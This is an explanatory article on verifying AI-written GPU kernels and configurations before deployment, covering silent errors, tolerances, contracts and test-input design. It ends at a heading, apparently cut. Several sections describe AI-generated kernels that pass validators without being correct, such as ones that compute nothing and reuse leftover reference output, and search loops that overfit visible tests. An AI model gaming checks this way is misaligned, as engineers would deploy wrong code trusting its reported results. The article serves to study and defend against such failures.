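# Trusting AI-generated optimizations in production: how to verify kernels and configurations before deployment, and what people should oversee

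## Kernels, configurations and how AI systems optimize them

Most of the arithmetic behind modern AI models runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of small calculations at the same time. A kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a GPU and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The software around the kernels has settings, such as how many requests a model server handles together or how much memory a database may use. A set of these settings is called a configuration, and an engineer can change it without changing the program's code.

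Kernels and configurations take a lot of work to tune by hand. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta engineers on the company's own optimization system, estimates that tuning one kernel for one kind of chip takes two to eight expert weeks, and reports that even marginal speedups save millions of dollars in running costs. Large language models now do a growing share of this tuning, but their wrong proposals often run without any error message and return numbers that look right. A very simple kernel can show how this happens.

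### One thread for each cell

*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) starts from a textbook matrix multiplication kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The kernel multiplies matrix A (M rows, K columns) by matrix B (K rows, N columns) to produce matrix C (M rows, N columns). Each cell of C is the sum of K products, calculated by multiplying each number in a row of A by the matching number in a column of B.

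The GPU runs this kernel as many threads. All threads run the same code, but each has its own number, which determines the cell it fills. Counting from zero, thread g fills the cell whose row is g / N, rounded down, and whose column is the remainder. If C has 1,000 columns, thread 2,345 fills the cell in row 2, column 345. Each thread adds up the K products for its cell, writes the sum and stops.

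Threads are grouped into blocks, and all threads in a block share the resources of one of the GPU's many processors, so a block on current GPUs can hold at most 1,024 threads, as NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* explains. The main program, which runs on the computer's ordinary processor (the CPU), therefore has to calculate how many blocks to launch. In the textbook kernel, that number is M × N / 1,024, rounded down.

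The kernel is correct only under conditions that appear nowhere in its code. Martínez and Sorensen list four: the matrices are already in GPU memory, their stated dimensions are accurate, their numbers are stored row after row without gaps, and M × N is a multiple of 1,024. A 1,000 by 1,000 result violates the last condition. It has a million cells and would need 976.56 blocks of 1,024 threads, but the program launches only 976. That makes 999,424 threads, so the last 576 cells of the bottom row never receive a value.

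| Size of C | Cells | Blocks launched | Cells never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 16,384 | 0 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 976 | 576 |
| 128 × 1,000 | 128,000 | 125 | 0 |
| 129 × 1,000 | 129,000 | 125 | 1,000 |

The two smaller sizes are closer to what happens in a model server. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, a post from the data company Databricks, Li, Khudia and Jin point out that the model fixes one dimension of a multiplication while the other changes with the number of tokens (pieces of text) in each request. Suppose the model fixes 1,000 columns. The kernel is then correct only when the number of tokens is a multiple of 128. At 129 tokens, the whole row for the last token is missing. Tests with only 128, 256 and 512 tokens would miss this error. KernelBench, a widely used set of tasks for AI-written kernels,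 would miss it too, because its square matrix multiplication task uses only the size 4,096, as Martínez and Sorensen note.

The standard fix, which NVIDIA's guide teaches to beginners, is to round the number of blocks up and have each thread check that its cell exists before doing anything else. In the million-cell case, this takes 977 blocks and leaves 448 threads idle, which adds almost no time.

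### Why no error appears

A CUDA kernel returns no value to the program that launched it. According to NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels*, its numerical results reach the CPU only because threads write them to global memory, the GPU's main memory. A thread that never ran writes nothing there. The launch does not return an error code either, according to *CUDA Debugging* (2021), a set of training slides from OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge. The launch is also asynchronous, so the CPU continues with other work before the kernel has finished or even started.

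CUDA reports some faults to programs that check for them. According to an NVIDIA developer post, bad launch settings, such as too many threads in a block, show up at once, while faults such as access to memory outside an array show up only after the CPU has waited for the GPU to finish. CUDA would not report the launch of 976 blocks as a fault, because the program is legal even though it computes the wrong result.

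A single missing line of code can cause either a crash or a silent error. If a programmer rounds the number of blocks up to 977 but forgets the bounds check, 448 surplus threads write past the end of C. If those addresses lie outside the program's memory, CUDA reports a fault and the bug can be fixed quickly. If they lie inside it, the threads overwrite other data and the program keeps running without reporting an error.

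An unwritten cell contains whatever the memory held before. In *Memory cleared after cudaFree*, a question on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes filling GPU memory with values, releasing it, requesting memory again and reading it. On Linux the user found the old values, but on Windows 10 only zeros. The leftover values may well be sensible numbers from an earlier calculation, and may even be the right answer. Testers usually compare a new kernel with a reference, the trusted and usually slower implementation that it is to replace. If the reference has just run, its results can still be in the memory that the new kernel receives. Martínez and Sorensen mention AI-generated kernels that compute nothing and pass the test for this reason.

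### What speed adds

The textbook kernel is slow, mainly because its threads repeatedly fetch the same numbers from global memory. Fast kernels copy a small tile of A and a small tile of B into shared memory, which is on the chip and accessible to all threads in a block. They do as much work as possible on these tiles before fetching the next pair. According to NVIDIA's *Shared Memory and Synchronization*, shared memory is roughly 100 times as fast as global memory and typically holds 48 to 228 kilobytes per processor.

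Threads that share data depend on each other's timing. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, 128 threads each copy one number into shared memory, and then thread 0 adds up all 128. An instruction called a barrier, placed between the two steps, makes every thread in the block wait until all of them have reached it. Without the barrier, thread 0 may start adding before the other numbers have arrived. Programmers call this a race. The result depends on which thread is quicker, so the kernel can run correctly a thousand times before it gives a wrong answer.

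Tiles also add conditions, since their dimensions have to fit the matrix, the block and each other. The textbook kernel had four unstated conditions, and its threads did not cooperate. A production kernel has many more conditions, and an AI system that rewrites the kernel has to satisfy all of them, including the unstated ones.

### Why two correct kernels give different numbers

It would be convenient if a new kernel had to match its reference bit for bit. Fast kernels usually cannot, because computers round after every addition. They store most numbers in floating point, that is, as a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 is gone. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* has an example with three numbers, here 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

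- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The researchers also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, summed them in each order, and got 102 different results.

Fast kernels reorder sums because much of their parallelism comes from splitting the additions among processors. For example, five processors can each add 20 numbers, and then one of them adds the five partial sums. The best split depends on the amount of work, so the order can change from one call to the next. Thinking Machines used the standard matrix multiplication routine in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to multiply one row of a matrix on its own and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to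 1,669.25, with inputs between −1,000 and 1,000 and single products as large as a million. These differences are not random, and in another of their tests the same multiplication on the same data gave identical bits 1,000 times in a row.

Martínez and Sorensen saw this effect when they submitted the textbook kernel for a KernelBench task in which each output is a sum of about a million products. The task's size met all the kernel's conditions, but the kernel failed, with a largest difference of 53.5 from PyTorch's answer. They then replaced only the plain running sum with Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error at each step and corrects for it in the next. The difference fell to about 0.03. The textbook kernel had computed the right function, but its sum was probably less accurate than PyTorch's, since the more careful sum was so close to PyTorch's.

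So a tester has to allow some difference, up to a limit called the tolerance. But a bug that changes the result by less than the tolerance also passes the test, as if it were rounding error.

### Propose, test, time, select

AI optimizers work by trial and error. A language model receives the reference code, often with the best kernel so far, error messages and timings, and writes a new version, called a candidate. A program called a validator compiles the candidate, compares its outputs with those of the reference code, and accepts or rejects it. The system times the candidates that pass, keeps the best and prompts the model to improve on them.

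Systems differ mostly in how strict the steps are and how they search. The original version of Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* required a kernel to compile and match the reference on five random inputs of one fixed shape, then measured the speedup. Meta's system scores each candidate by dividing the PyTorch version's running time by the candidate's, and gives a zero to any candidate that fails to compile, crashes or fails the correctness check. It generates new candidates from the high scorers until the budget runs out, progress stalls or the score reaches a target.

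Choosing the fastest candidate that passes validation can make the final kernel much more likely to be wrong than a typical accepted candidate. Suppose 200 candidates pass the validator. Of these, 198 are correct and reach speedups of up to 1.6x. The other two reach 3x because they skip part of the work on inputs that the validator never tries. Only 1% of the accepted candidates are wrong, but the loop picks the fastest, so it is certain to give the engineers a wrong kernel and start the next round from it. A validator's error rate over all candidates is therefore a poor guide to its error rate among winners. A longer search makes the problem worse because it gives rare false accepts (wrong candidates that pass) more chances to appear.

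An AI system can overfit to its tests without any intent to cheat. "A model optimizes the score you give it," Li and colleagues write of Proteus, the Databricks system. One of their candidates performed well on the input sizes in the visible test set and poorly on sizes outside it, as one would expect from any search with access to the tests used to score it.

Companies already run such loops on models that they serve. Meta's engineers say theirs runs continuously in production, generating kernels for hundreds of models, with speedups of 1.2 to 17 times over PyTorch. Baseten's *Agentic kernels in production* reports that kernels from its agents cut the response time of the image generator Qwen-Image by 42.3% in its serving software. Together AI, which also hosts models, has agents rewrite and fuse the kernels that a model runs to produce an answer. Its *Last year we built megakernels. This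 year we deleted them* claims a 28% gain over the company's own hand-written version on one small model. An engineer signs off each change before it goes live, according to Cross (2026) in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*. These are vendors' figures for their own products. Databricks is more cautious and says that a reliable, production-ready system for generating kernels remains a challenge.

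### The same result, and faster

Anyone who recommends a new kernel claims that it does the same thing as the old one and that it is faster. Either claim can be true without the other. In one Proteus run, the first candidate passed validation but was slower than the reference, so the system kept it only as a starting point.

The claims also need different evidence. The claim of sameness covers every input the kernel may receive in use. A single counterexample refutes it, and no number of passed tests can establish it for a realistic range of inputs. Speed is a measurement, true for a particular chip, input size and load. Meta's score combines the two in one number. This is sensible for steering a search, but the score is easy to misread afterwards because zero means the candidate failed, while any number above zero measures only speed. A kernel with a speedup of 17 has passed only the same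 correctness check as one with a speedup of 1.2.

"The same thing" is also incomplete until someone specifies the inputs. The strongest kernel in that Proteus run is safe for one particular shape, a batch of four with two other dimensions at 128, and is not offered as a general replacement. The Stanford group deliberately fixed KernelBench's shapes because it wanted specialized kernels. Such specialization is fine as long as the surrounding program sends all other shapes to a different kernel. Even the textbook kernel's multiple-of-1,024 requirement is harmless once it is documented and the calling program enforces it.

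It is occasionally easy to check that an optimization leaves a model's outputs unchanged. Baseten's agents found that two image models repeatedly converted the same constant scaling factors into another format. The agents moved the conversion to load time, which cut response times by 7.3% and 6.1%. The arithmetic did not change and the outputs were bit-for-bit identical, so a tester can require an exact match without an error tolerance.

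### Where there is no reference output

Configurations are harder to define than kernels. Modular's *Kernel optimization for LLM inference* distinguishes the two kinds of work by scope. Kernel work makes a single operation run faster, while system work makes requests flow more efficiently through the whole service, using choices such as batching, caching and load balancing across GPUs. Some settings are borderline. A kernel's tile size, for example, is a setting, but a tester can still compare the kernel's output with a reference.

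Comparing outputs reveals almost nothing about whether a database's memory limit is a good one, because queries return the same rows either way. A bad limit can make the machine run out of memory when two large queries arrive together, or make the slowest 1% of requests much slower while the average improves. The validator has no correct number to compare with, only measurements taken under a trial load that may not resemble next month's. Validation therefore has to show that nothing else people depend on gets worse, rather than that outputs stay the same, and someone has to list what those things are.

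A setting that seems to affect only speed can also change a model's answers. For example, the number of requests that a model server handles together changes how the kernels split their sums, which changes the last digits of the results. Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can then produce different replies, neither of which is the reference, even when nobody has changed a kernel.

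## Stating what the replacement must preserve and how close is close enough

The textbook matrix kernel depended on four unwritten conditions. A contract lists such conditions and every other property that a replacement must keep. Without a contract, two kernels can give different results and nobody can say whether either is wrong. For example, *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) describes a kernel that "supports FP8", an 8-bit number format. That description fits a kernel that keeps its running totals in 16 bits, one that keeps them in 32 bits, and one that silently switches to a larger format for awkward matrix shapes. Their results can differ by around 1%.

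Veit proposes a standard form for contracts, with eight parts. Each contract has an identifier and specifies which operations it covers, which inputs it allows, how the output must relate to a reference, how large a difference is acceptable, which program serves as the reference, how to run the test, and what pattern of errors indicates a violation. Veit applies this form to twelve classes of silent failure in four families: loss of precision, changes in the order of operations, compiler changes, and exceptional values such as infinity.

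### A contract for RMSNorm

RMSNorm is a small operation that many language models apply several times for each token. It takes a row of numbers and rescales it to a typical size of about 1:

yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

The weights w come from training, and ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero. If the row is (3, 4) and both weights are 1, the mean of the squares is 12.5, its square root is 3.54, and the output is (0.85, 1.13).

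A contract for a new RMSNorm kernel could contain the clauses below. The values are examples for a model whose rows have 4,096 numbers.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Shapes | 1 to 65,536 rows of 4,096 numbers; any other shape raises an error |
| Number formats | Inputs, weights and outputs in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits |
| Memory layout | Rows follow each other without gaps; the kernel leaves its inputs unchanged and writes to new memory |
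| Accumulation | The kernel adds up the squares in fp32, the usual 32-bit format with about seven significant digits |
| NaN and infinity | A NaN makes its whole row NaN; an infinity becomes NaN and the rest of its row zero |
| Repeatability | The same input on the same GPU and software gives identical bits |
| Gradients | Gradients for x and w meet their own tolerances (only if the kernel is for training) |
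| Hardware limits | The kernel compiles for the target GPU and fits its registers and shared memory |

In the shape clause, requiring an error for unsupported shapes matters as much as listing the supported ones. Veit's sample contract for an attention kernel allows three values for one dimension (64, 128 and 256) and requires an error for all others. A kernel that accepts 96 and silently returns wrong numbers violates the contract.

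Naming a number format does not always determine the precision of the arithmetic. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, multiplies fp32 matrices in TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs. TF32 keeps only 10 of the 23 bits that fp32 stores for a number's digits. PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication but on for convolutions. Martínez and Sorensen tested five AI-generated Triton kernels for matrix multiplication, and all of them failed KernelBench's check. When they changed one setting to force full fp32 multiplication, all five passed. The kernels had failed because nobody had specified which kind of fp32 arithmetic the task required, not because they had a bug.

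The accumulation clause is needed because low-precision formats can lose small numbers added to a large total. In fp16, another 16-bit format, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. A running total of 4,096 ones therefore stops increasing at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. For a row of 4,096 ones, RMSNorm would then calculate a mean square of 0.5 instead of 1 and return values that are 41% too large. PyTorch typically accumulates half-precision matrix products in fp32.

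A good contract fixes where a kernel rounds but leaves the order of additions open. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, calls the list of rounding decisions a precision plan. It specifies the format of each stored value and running total, but not the order of additions or the tile sizes, which offer most of the room for speedup. For RMSNorm, the plan must specify whether the kernel rounds the rescaled row to bf16 before multiplying by the weights. Liger-Kernel, an open-source library, offers both versions, which give slightly different results and are both correct.

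Requiring identical bits on every run can slow a kernel. Veit cites a measurement in which this requirement reduced the throughput of one attention kernel's gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. It should have little effect on speed for the outputs of RMSNorm, because one block can process a whole row in a fixed order. The gradient for the weights is harder to make repeatable, because it sums contributions from all rows, and blocks may finish in any order. A contract can therefore require identical bits for one output and only a tolerance for another.

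The last two clauses need separate tests. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, check gradients by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes. They also check whether the compiled kernel fits the chip. The official training kernel for Mamba-3, a language model architecture, fails this check on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs because, at its normal settings, it requests 544 columns of a special on-chip memory that has only 512. It then falls back to settings that are 38.7 times slower, according to a bug report.

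The contract also needs a test. Veit asks for at least one correct kernel that satisfies it and one wrong kernel that passes simple checks but violates it, such as an RMSNorm that sums in fp16. If the test procedure cannot tell the two apart, the contract or the procedure needs more work. This advice is sensible, but *Kernel Contracts* is mostly a proposal. It calls one of its tolerances a placeholder, and its formula for sums causes problems described below.

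### Whether a kernel should pass on a NaN

NaN ("not a number") is the result of operations such as 0/0. Ordinary arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN, so a single one soon spreads through a calculation and people notice. But CUDA's standard function fmaxf returns 0 as the maximum of NaN and 0. A kernel that uses fmaxf to replace negative numbers with zero therefore also replaces NaNs with zero, while PyTorch's version of the operation passes them on.

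Under Veit's contract for exceptional values, a kernel must declare whether it passes NaNs on, masks them in a documented way, or raises an error. Existing libraries handle NaNs differently. Veit cites a comparison of hardware platforms in which one operation on AMD GPUs replaced NaNs with values interpolated from nearby data, and an operation on Apple's GPUs turned them into zeros.

Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement kernel should pass NaNs on. If the PyTorch module it replaces returns a NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the behavior has changed. Passing NaNs on also helped them find a bug that let a model's internal state grow without limit. While they were training the model with their own kernels, the bug produced a NaN near step 250, and the kernels passed it on. A kernel that turned the NaN into an ordinary number would have let training continue on corrupted values.

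Shah and Shrestha concede, however, that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. If the surrounding program guarantees finite inputs, the clause can reject a kernel for something that never happens in use. For some services, a masked value may even be better than a reply that fails completely. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of validators for AI-written kernels, uses a more lenient rule. A candidate fails if it returns a NaN where the reference returns a number, but the comparison stays unresolved if the reference itself returns a NaN or infinity.

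The case for passing NaNs on is stronger for a general replacement, because downstream monitoring can't detect a NaN that the kernel has removed. An exception is reasonable if the calling program checks its inputs and this is written in the contract. The decision strongly affects how many kernels count as broken. In Shah and Shrestha's audit of accepted kernels, 868 of the 1,043 that failed regardless of tolerance had lost a NaN or infinity.

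### The standard test

For ordinary numbers, most testers compare each element of the output with the reference and require

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every element. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows more error for larger values. Suppose both are 10⁻⁴. If the reference value is 100, the candidate may be off by 0.0101, or about 0.01%. If the reference value is 0.001, the candidate may be off by about 0.0001, or about 10%.

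KernelBench sets both tolerances to 10⁻⁴ for fp32 and 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats. Its original version used 10⁻² throughout. AMD's *include/ck_tile/host/check_err.hpp Source File* contains the same formula, with a separate check for infinities.

Engineers usually pick these tolerances by hand and tend to loosen them over time. Shi searched the histories of eleven open-source kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. A current Liger-Kernel test in bf16 accepts an absolute difference of 10,000.

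### A wrong kernel that passes and a correct kernel that fails

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides the results by their sum. The longer the row, the smaller the shares, while atol stays the same:

| Numbers in the row | Average output | Error allowed at 10⁻⁴, as a share of the average output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
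| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 393,216 | 0.0000025 | 3,900% |

KernelBench's softmax task uses the size in the last row. At that size, with inputs between 0 and 1, no correct output can exceed 7 × 10⁻⁶, so a kernel that fills the whole matrix with zeros passes. Martínez and Sorensen also got three kernels with less obvious faults past the test: one skipped half of its writes, one stored every value one position too far to the right, and one lacked a barrier. On a smaller matrix, the first two were off by up to 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, both above the limit.

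The opposite failure occurred with the textbook kernel, which was rejected because its result for a matrix-vector multiplication differed from PyTorch's by 53.5. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.25, and the 1,048,576 products in each output add up to about 262,000. (The paper describes the outputs as "of order one", which is probably a slip.) KernelBench then allows an error of about 26, so the kernel's error is about twice the limit, although it is only 0.02% of the output.

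A smaller atol and a slightly larger rtol would give the right verdict in both cases, but would fail when positive and negative terms cancel, because the sum can then be close to zero while the rounding error still depends on the size of the terms. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300 and found that a correct kernel that added 4,096 terms no longer met KernelBench's original tolerance. The same tolerance was far too loose in other tests. When the researchers planted thousands of small faults in correct kernels, KernelBench's check missed 78.6% of the faults that reduced precision and 8.7% of those that changed the arithmetic, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus.

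Even for a single kernel, the right tolerance depends on the input. In Shi's simulations, correct versions of the RMSNorm gradient kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows very close to zero. A tolerance that covers both is 20 times too loose for the ordinary inputs.

### Better ways to set the limit

One solution is to work out how much error rounding can cause. If all the roundings in a sum of N numbers went the same way, the relative error could grow in proportion to N. Usually they go both ways and partly cancel, so the error grows more like √N, as does the distance from the start after N random steps left or right. Shah and Shrestha therefore use a limit of about

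4 · ε · √N · scale

ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format (not the constant in RMSNorm), and scale adjusts the limit to the size of the values. For fp32, ε is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. If N is 4,096, its square root is 64 and the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ · scale.

If scale is the size of a correct output, this formula classifies both of the earlier kernels correctly. For softmax, the limit becomes 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the all-zeros kernel fails because its error is more than 3,000 times that. For the matrix-vector multiplication, the limit becomes 128, so the textbook kernel passes.

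The choice of scale for the error limit is crucial. Veit's contract for sums and averages allows an error of N · ε times the largest input. This is a sensible worst case for an average, but it is too strict for a long sum of positive numbers, because the running total becomes much larger than any single input. In the matrix-vector task, the contract would allow an error of 0.125, and the textbook kernel would fail.

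The √N rule also fails when rounding errors do not cancel. In one of Shi's examples, a program rounds a single factor to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds up the results. The same rounding error of 1/512 enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total error is exactly 8. A tolerance calculated for independent errors is only 1.42, so a correct result fails the check. Shi also found that Triton's matrix multiplication was biased toward zero on both GPUs tested.

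Shi's own tool, numoracle, tracks which errors share a source and calculates a separate limit for every output element. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each GPU and caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. To use it, someone has to write a reference with a precision plan, which took 10 to 29 lines for the Liger kernels. The check typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, but still only around ten milliseconds on the faster GPU. On some extreme inputs, the tool cannot calculate a usable limit and returns "inconclusive".

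KernelAudit measures the reference's rounding error instead of deriving it. For an fp32 task it works as follows:

1. Run the reference twice on the same input with the same weights, once in fp32 and once in fp64, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits.
2. Calculate the absolute and relative difference for every output element, and take the 99th percentile of each.
3. Multiply both by 4 to get atol and rtol, but use at least 10⁻⁸ for atol and 10⁻⁵ for rtol.
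4. If the calculated rtol exceeds 10⁻³, leave the case unresolved. Otherwise apply the standard test to the candidate and the fp32 reference.

This requires only reference code that can run in fp64, not an analysis of the operation. Li, Song and colleagues call it an empirical acceptance policy and do not claim that it bounds the error. The table applies the rules to the two earlier examples. The KernelAudit figures are estimates that assume PyTorch's softmax is accurate to at least 0.1% and its matrix-vector result is off by about 0.03, the difference that remained after Kahan summation.

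| | Softmax | Matrix-vector multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Typical correct output | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 262,000 |
| Error of the submitted kernel | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ (all zeros) | 53.5 (textbook kernel) |
| KernelBench's limit | 10⁻⁴ | 26 |
| Limit from 4ε√N · scale | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 128 |
| KernelAudit's limit | 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 |

The zeros fail both of the newer rules, but the textbook kernel passes the derived limit and fails KernelAudit's. The derived limit allows any reasonable order of additions, while KernelAudit's requires roughly the accuracy of PyTorch, which adds more carefully. Either limit can be right, so the contract has to specify whether the replacement only has to compute the correct function in fp32 or also has to be about as accurate as the code it replaces.

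An inaccurate reference can make a more accurate kernel fail. For one element of an RMSNorm gradient in bf16, Shi reports 0.00146491 from an fp64 calculation, 0.00146484 from Liger's kernel, and 0.0018158 from PyTorch in bf16. PyTorch's value is 24% too large, so a comparison with PyTorch flags the accurate kernel as wrong. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks whose official references violate the benchmark's tolerance when compared with their fp64 versions. Comparing the candidate with an fp64 result is therefore safer, unless the contract requires it to reproduce the old kernel's rounding.

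Teams can also set the absolute tolerance (atol) from past runs. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, ran known correct kernels on many inputs and recorded the largest error in each run. For each operation and number format, the new atol is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. For attention in fp16, atol fell from 0.05 to 0.000023.

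Sarkar then applied the fitted limits to seven kernels with deliberate bugs. The validator flagged 2,034 of their 2,467 test runs (82.4%), up from 1,805 (73.2%) under the old limit. It also wrongly rejected 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels, up from none. Detection improved most for softmax kernels that mishandled the end of a row, because their errors had fallen within the old limit at most sizes.

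The false-reject rate on new inputs is probably higher than 1.1%, because the limits were tested on the same runs used to fit them. When Shi fitted limits by this method and applied them to later runs, the limits rejected 31% to 41% of the correct runs, depending on the library. Sarkar's data also come from a single GPU model, and Veit objects in principle to basing tolerances on measurements. If the measured kernel is inaccurate, its errors become part of the standard for judging the replacement.

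For a simple operation such as a sum or RMSNorm, a derived limit is the best starting point because it needs no earlier runs and its assumptions are explicit. KernelAudit's method is more practical for long reference programs that are tedious to analyze. Fitted limits are useful for finding old tolerances that are thousands of times too loose, but they need new correct runs whenever the inputs change.

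### What no tolerance can express

A tolerance only limits the distance between two numbers, so it cannot cover several clauses of the contract. The difference between NaN and 0.5 is NaN, so no value of atol can determine whether a kernel may replace one with the other. A kernel can return different bits on every run while each result stays within the tolerance. It can also pass every individual comparison while overwriting its inputs, or while reusing the same memory for every output, so that a second call destroys the first result. The output numbers do not show whether the kernel did the work itself or called a library the task forbids.

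Some wrong kernels return numbers that a correct kernel could have produced, so a test that accepts every legitimate result for an input must accept these too. Suppose an RMSNorm kernel adds the constant ε = 10⁻⁶ after taking the square root instead of before. For a row with a mean square of 1, this changes the output by one part in two million, which is far below bf16's precision. For a row with a mean square of 10⁻⁶, the kernel multiplies by 999 instead of 707. Any sensible tolerance would catch that error, but only if the tester includes a row that small.

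## Testing a kernel on inputs chosen to break it

Random inputs practically never contain the row of small values that exposes the misplaced ε. KernelBench draws most of its inputs uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the mean square of a row of 4,096 numbers is close to 0.33.

### What a clean run of random tests shows

Suppose a kernel is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

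p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A kernel that is wrong on 45% of its inputs still passes five tests one time in twenty. When n is large, a kernel that is wrong on about 3/n of its inputs has the same chance of passing n tests. So a kernel that has passed a thousand tests could still fail about 3,000 times a day if a service runs it a million times a day.

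Even these bounds hold only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Du and colleagues give two examples of bugs that inputs between 0 and 1 can never expose. One is a missing ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving it out changes nothing when there are no negative numbers to replace. The other is a softmax that omits a step most implementations include: subtracting the largest number in the row before raising e to each power. Without this step, an input of 100 overflows fp32 and the result is NaN, but inputs below 1 give correct results.

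Testing with more inputs of the same kind therefore adds little. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 838 published AI-written CUDA kernels. They rejected 177 using five random inputs per kernel and 179 using 32.

A test can miss a bug even when its inputs look varied. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that should add up 64 numbers for each output but stops one step early and adds only 32. With KernelBench's inputs, nearly all of these numbers lie between −0.4 and −0.1, so both the full sum and the half sum are well below zero. The next operation, GELU, turns such sums into almost exactly zero, so the two results look the same. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, they differed by at most 0.0005, within the tolerance of 0.01. Inputs that push the sums above zero would expose the bug.

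Choosing test inputs carefully helps much more than adding more of them. Of the 7,384 detectable faults that Du and colleagues planted, KernelBench's five random inputs caught 83.1%. Two inputs per task, selected for the faults they expose, caught 98.0%. They still caught 94.8% of faults that weren't used to select them. A good pair usually consists of one ordinary random input and one that targets a particular weakness. The ordinary input is needed because, in a matrix of mostly zeros, a kernel that reads the wrong cell often reads another zero, so the fault can go undetected.

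### Extreme values and unusual shapes

Shah and Shrestha turned the contract classes that Veit had proposed into twelve gates, each of which tests one property and returns pass or fail. The broadest gate runs the candidate on zeros, values around a million and a millionth, numbers so small that the format can barely represent them, and long sequences. It catches overflow and missing safeguards. It caught an RMSNorm kernel that returned NaN for large but finite inputs (10⁶), even though the kernel had passed KernelBench's test at both its old and its current tolerance.

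Another gate changes the batch size, length and width. It catches errors like the textbook kernel's missing row, as well as kernels that mishandle the end of a row. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted such a bug in a softmax kernel. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of four and pads a row of three with one extra value. The padding should be minus infinity, because e to that power adds 0 to the sum. The buggy kernel pads with 0, and e⁰ adds 1. For the row (0, 0, 0) it returns 0.25 three times instead of 0.33. A row of 256 needs no padding, so the same kernel handles it correctly.

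Sarkar's full collection has 26 small kernels. Sixteen are correct, and ten contain mistakes that language models typically make, such as a forgotten square root in RMSNorm. Sarkar tested them by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The inputs varied in shape and used fp32 and fp16. The fuzzer flagged all ten buggy kernels and none of the correct ones, and the results were the same on five GPU models.

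A companion study, Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), compared seven ways of generating inputs for these kernels. The table shows five of them.

| Inputs | Runs of buggy kernels flagged | Runs of correct kernels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 5% of values NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
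| Mixed sizes, extreme values including NaN | 99% | 94% |

The regular sizes never exposed either of the two softmax padding bugs. Boundary sizes are not always better, however. In 25% of runs, they exposed a missing division by √D in an attention kernel, compared with 50% for mixed sizes. This is probably because the division matters less when D is small, and not at all when D is 1. A test suite therefore needs both awkward and ordinary sizes.

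The false alarms in the last two rows come from the validator, which flagged every NaN in an output even if the reference returned the same NaN. Very large values can also make a correct kernel fail through ordinary rounding. Du and colleagues counted 107 such false rejects when they rebuilt Sarkar's fuzzer with values spanning six powers of ten, although Sarkar's default values run only from −10 to 10. It is sensible to try each new test input on a known-correct kernel before using it to reject anything.

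Sarkar reports that a test with one fixed shape accepted all the buggy kernels, which is good evidence for testing several shapes but weaker evidence against the standard test. Li and colleagues adapted eleven test strategies to the same collection, and all eleven, including a plain test with five random inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻², caught all ten bugs. Their own broadest test plan also flagged seven of the 16 correct kernels, each time on values close to overflow.

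### Precision, NaNs and infinities

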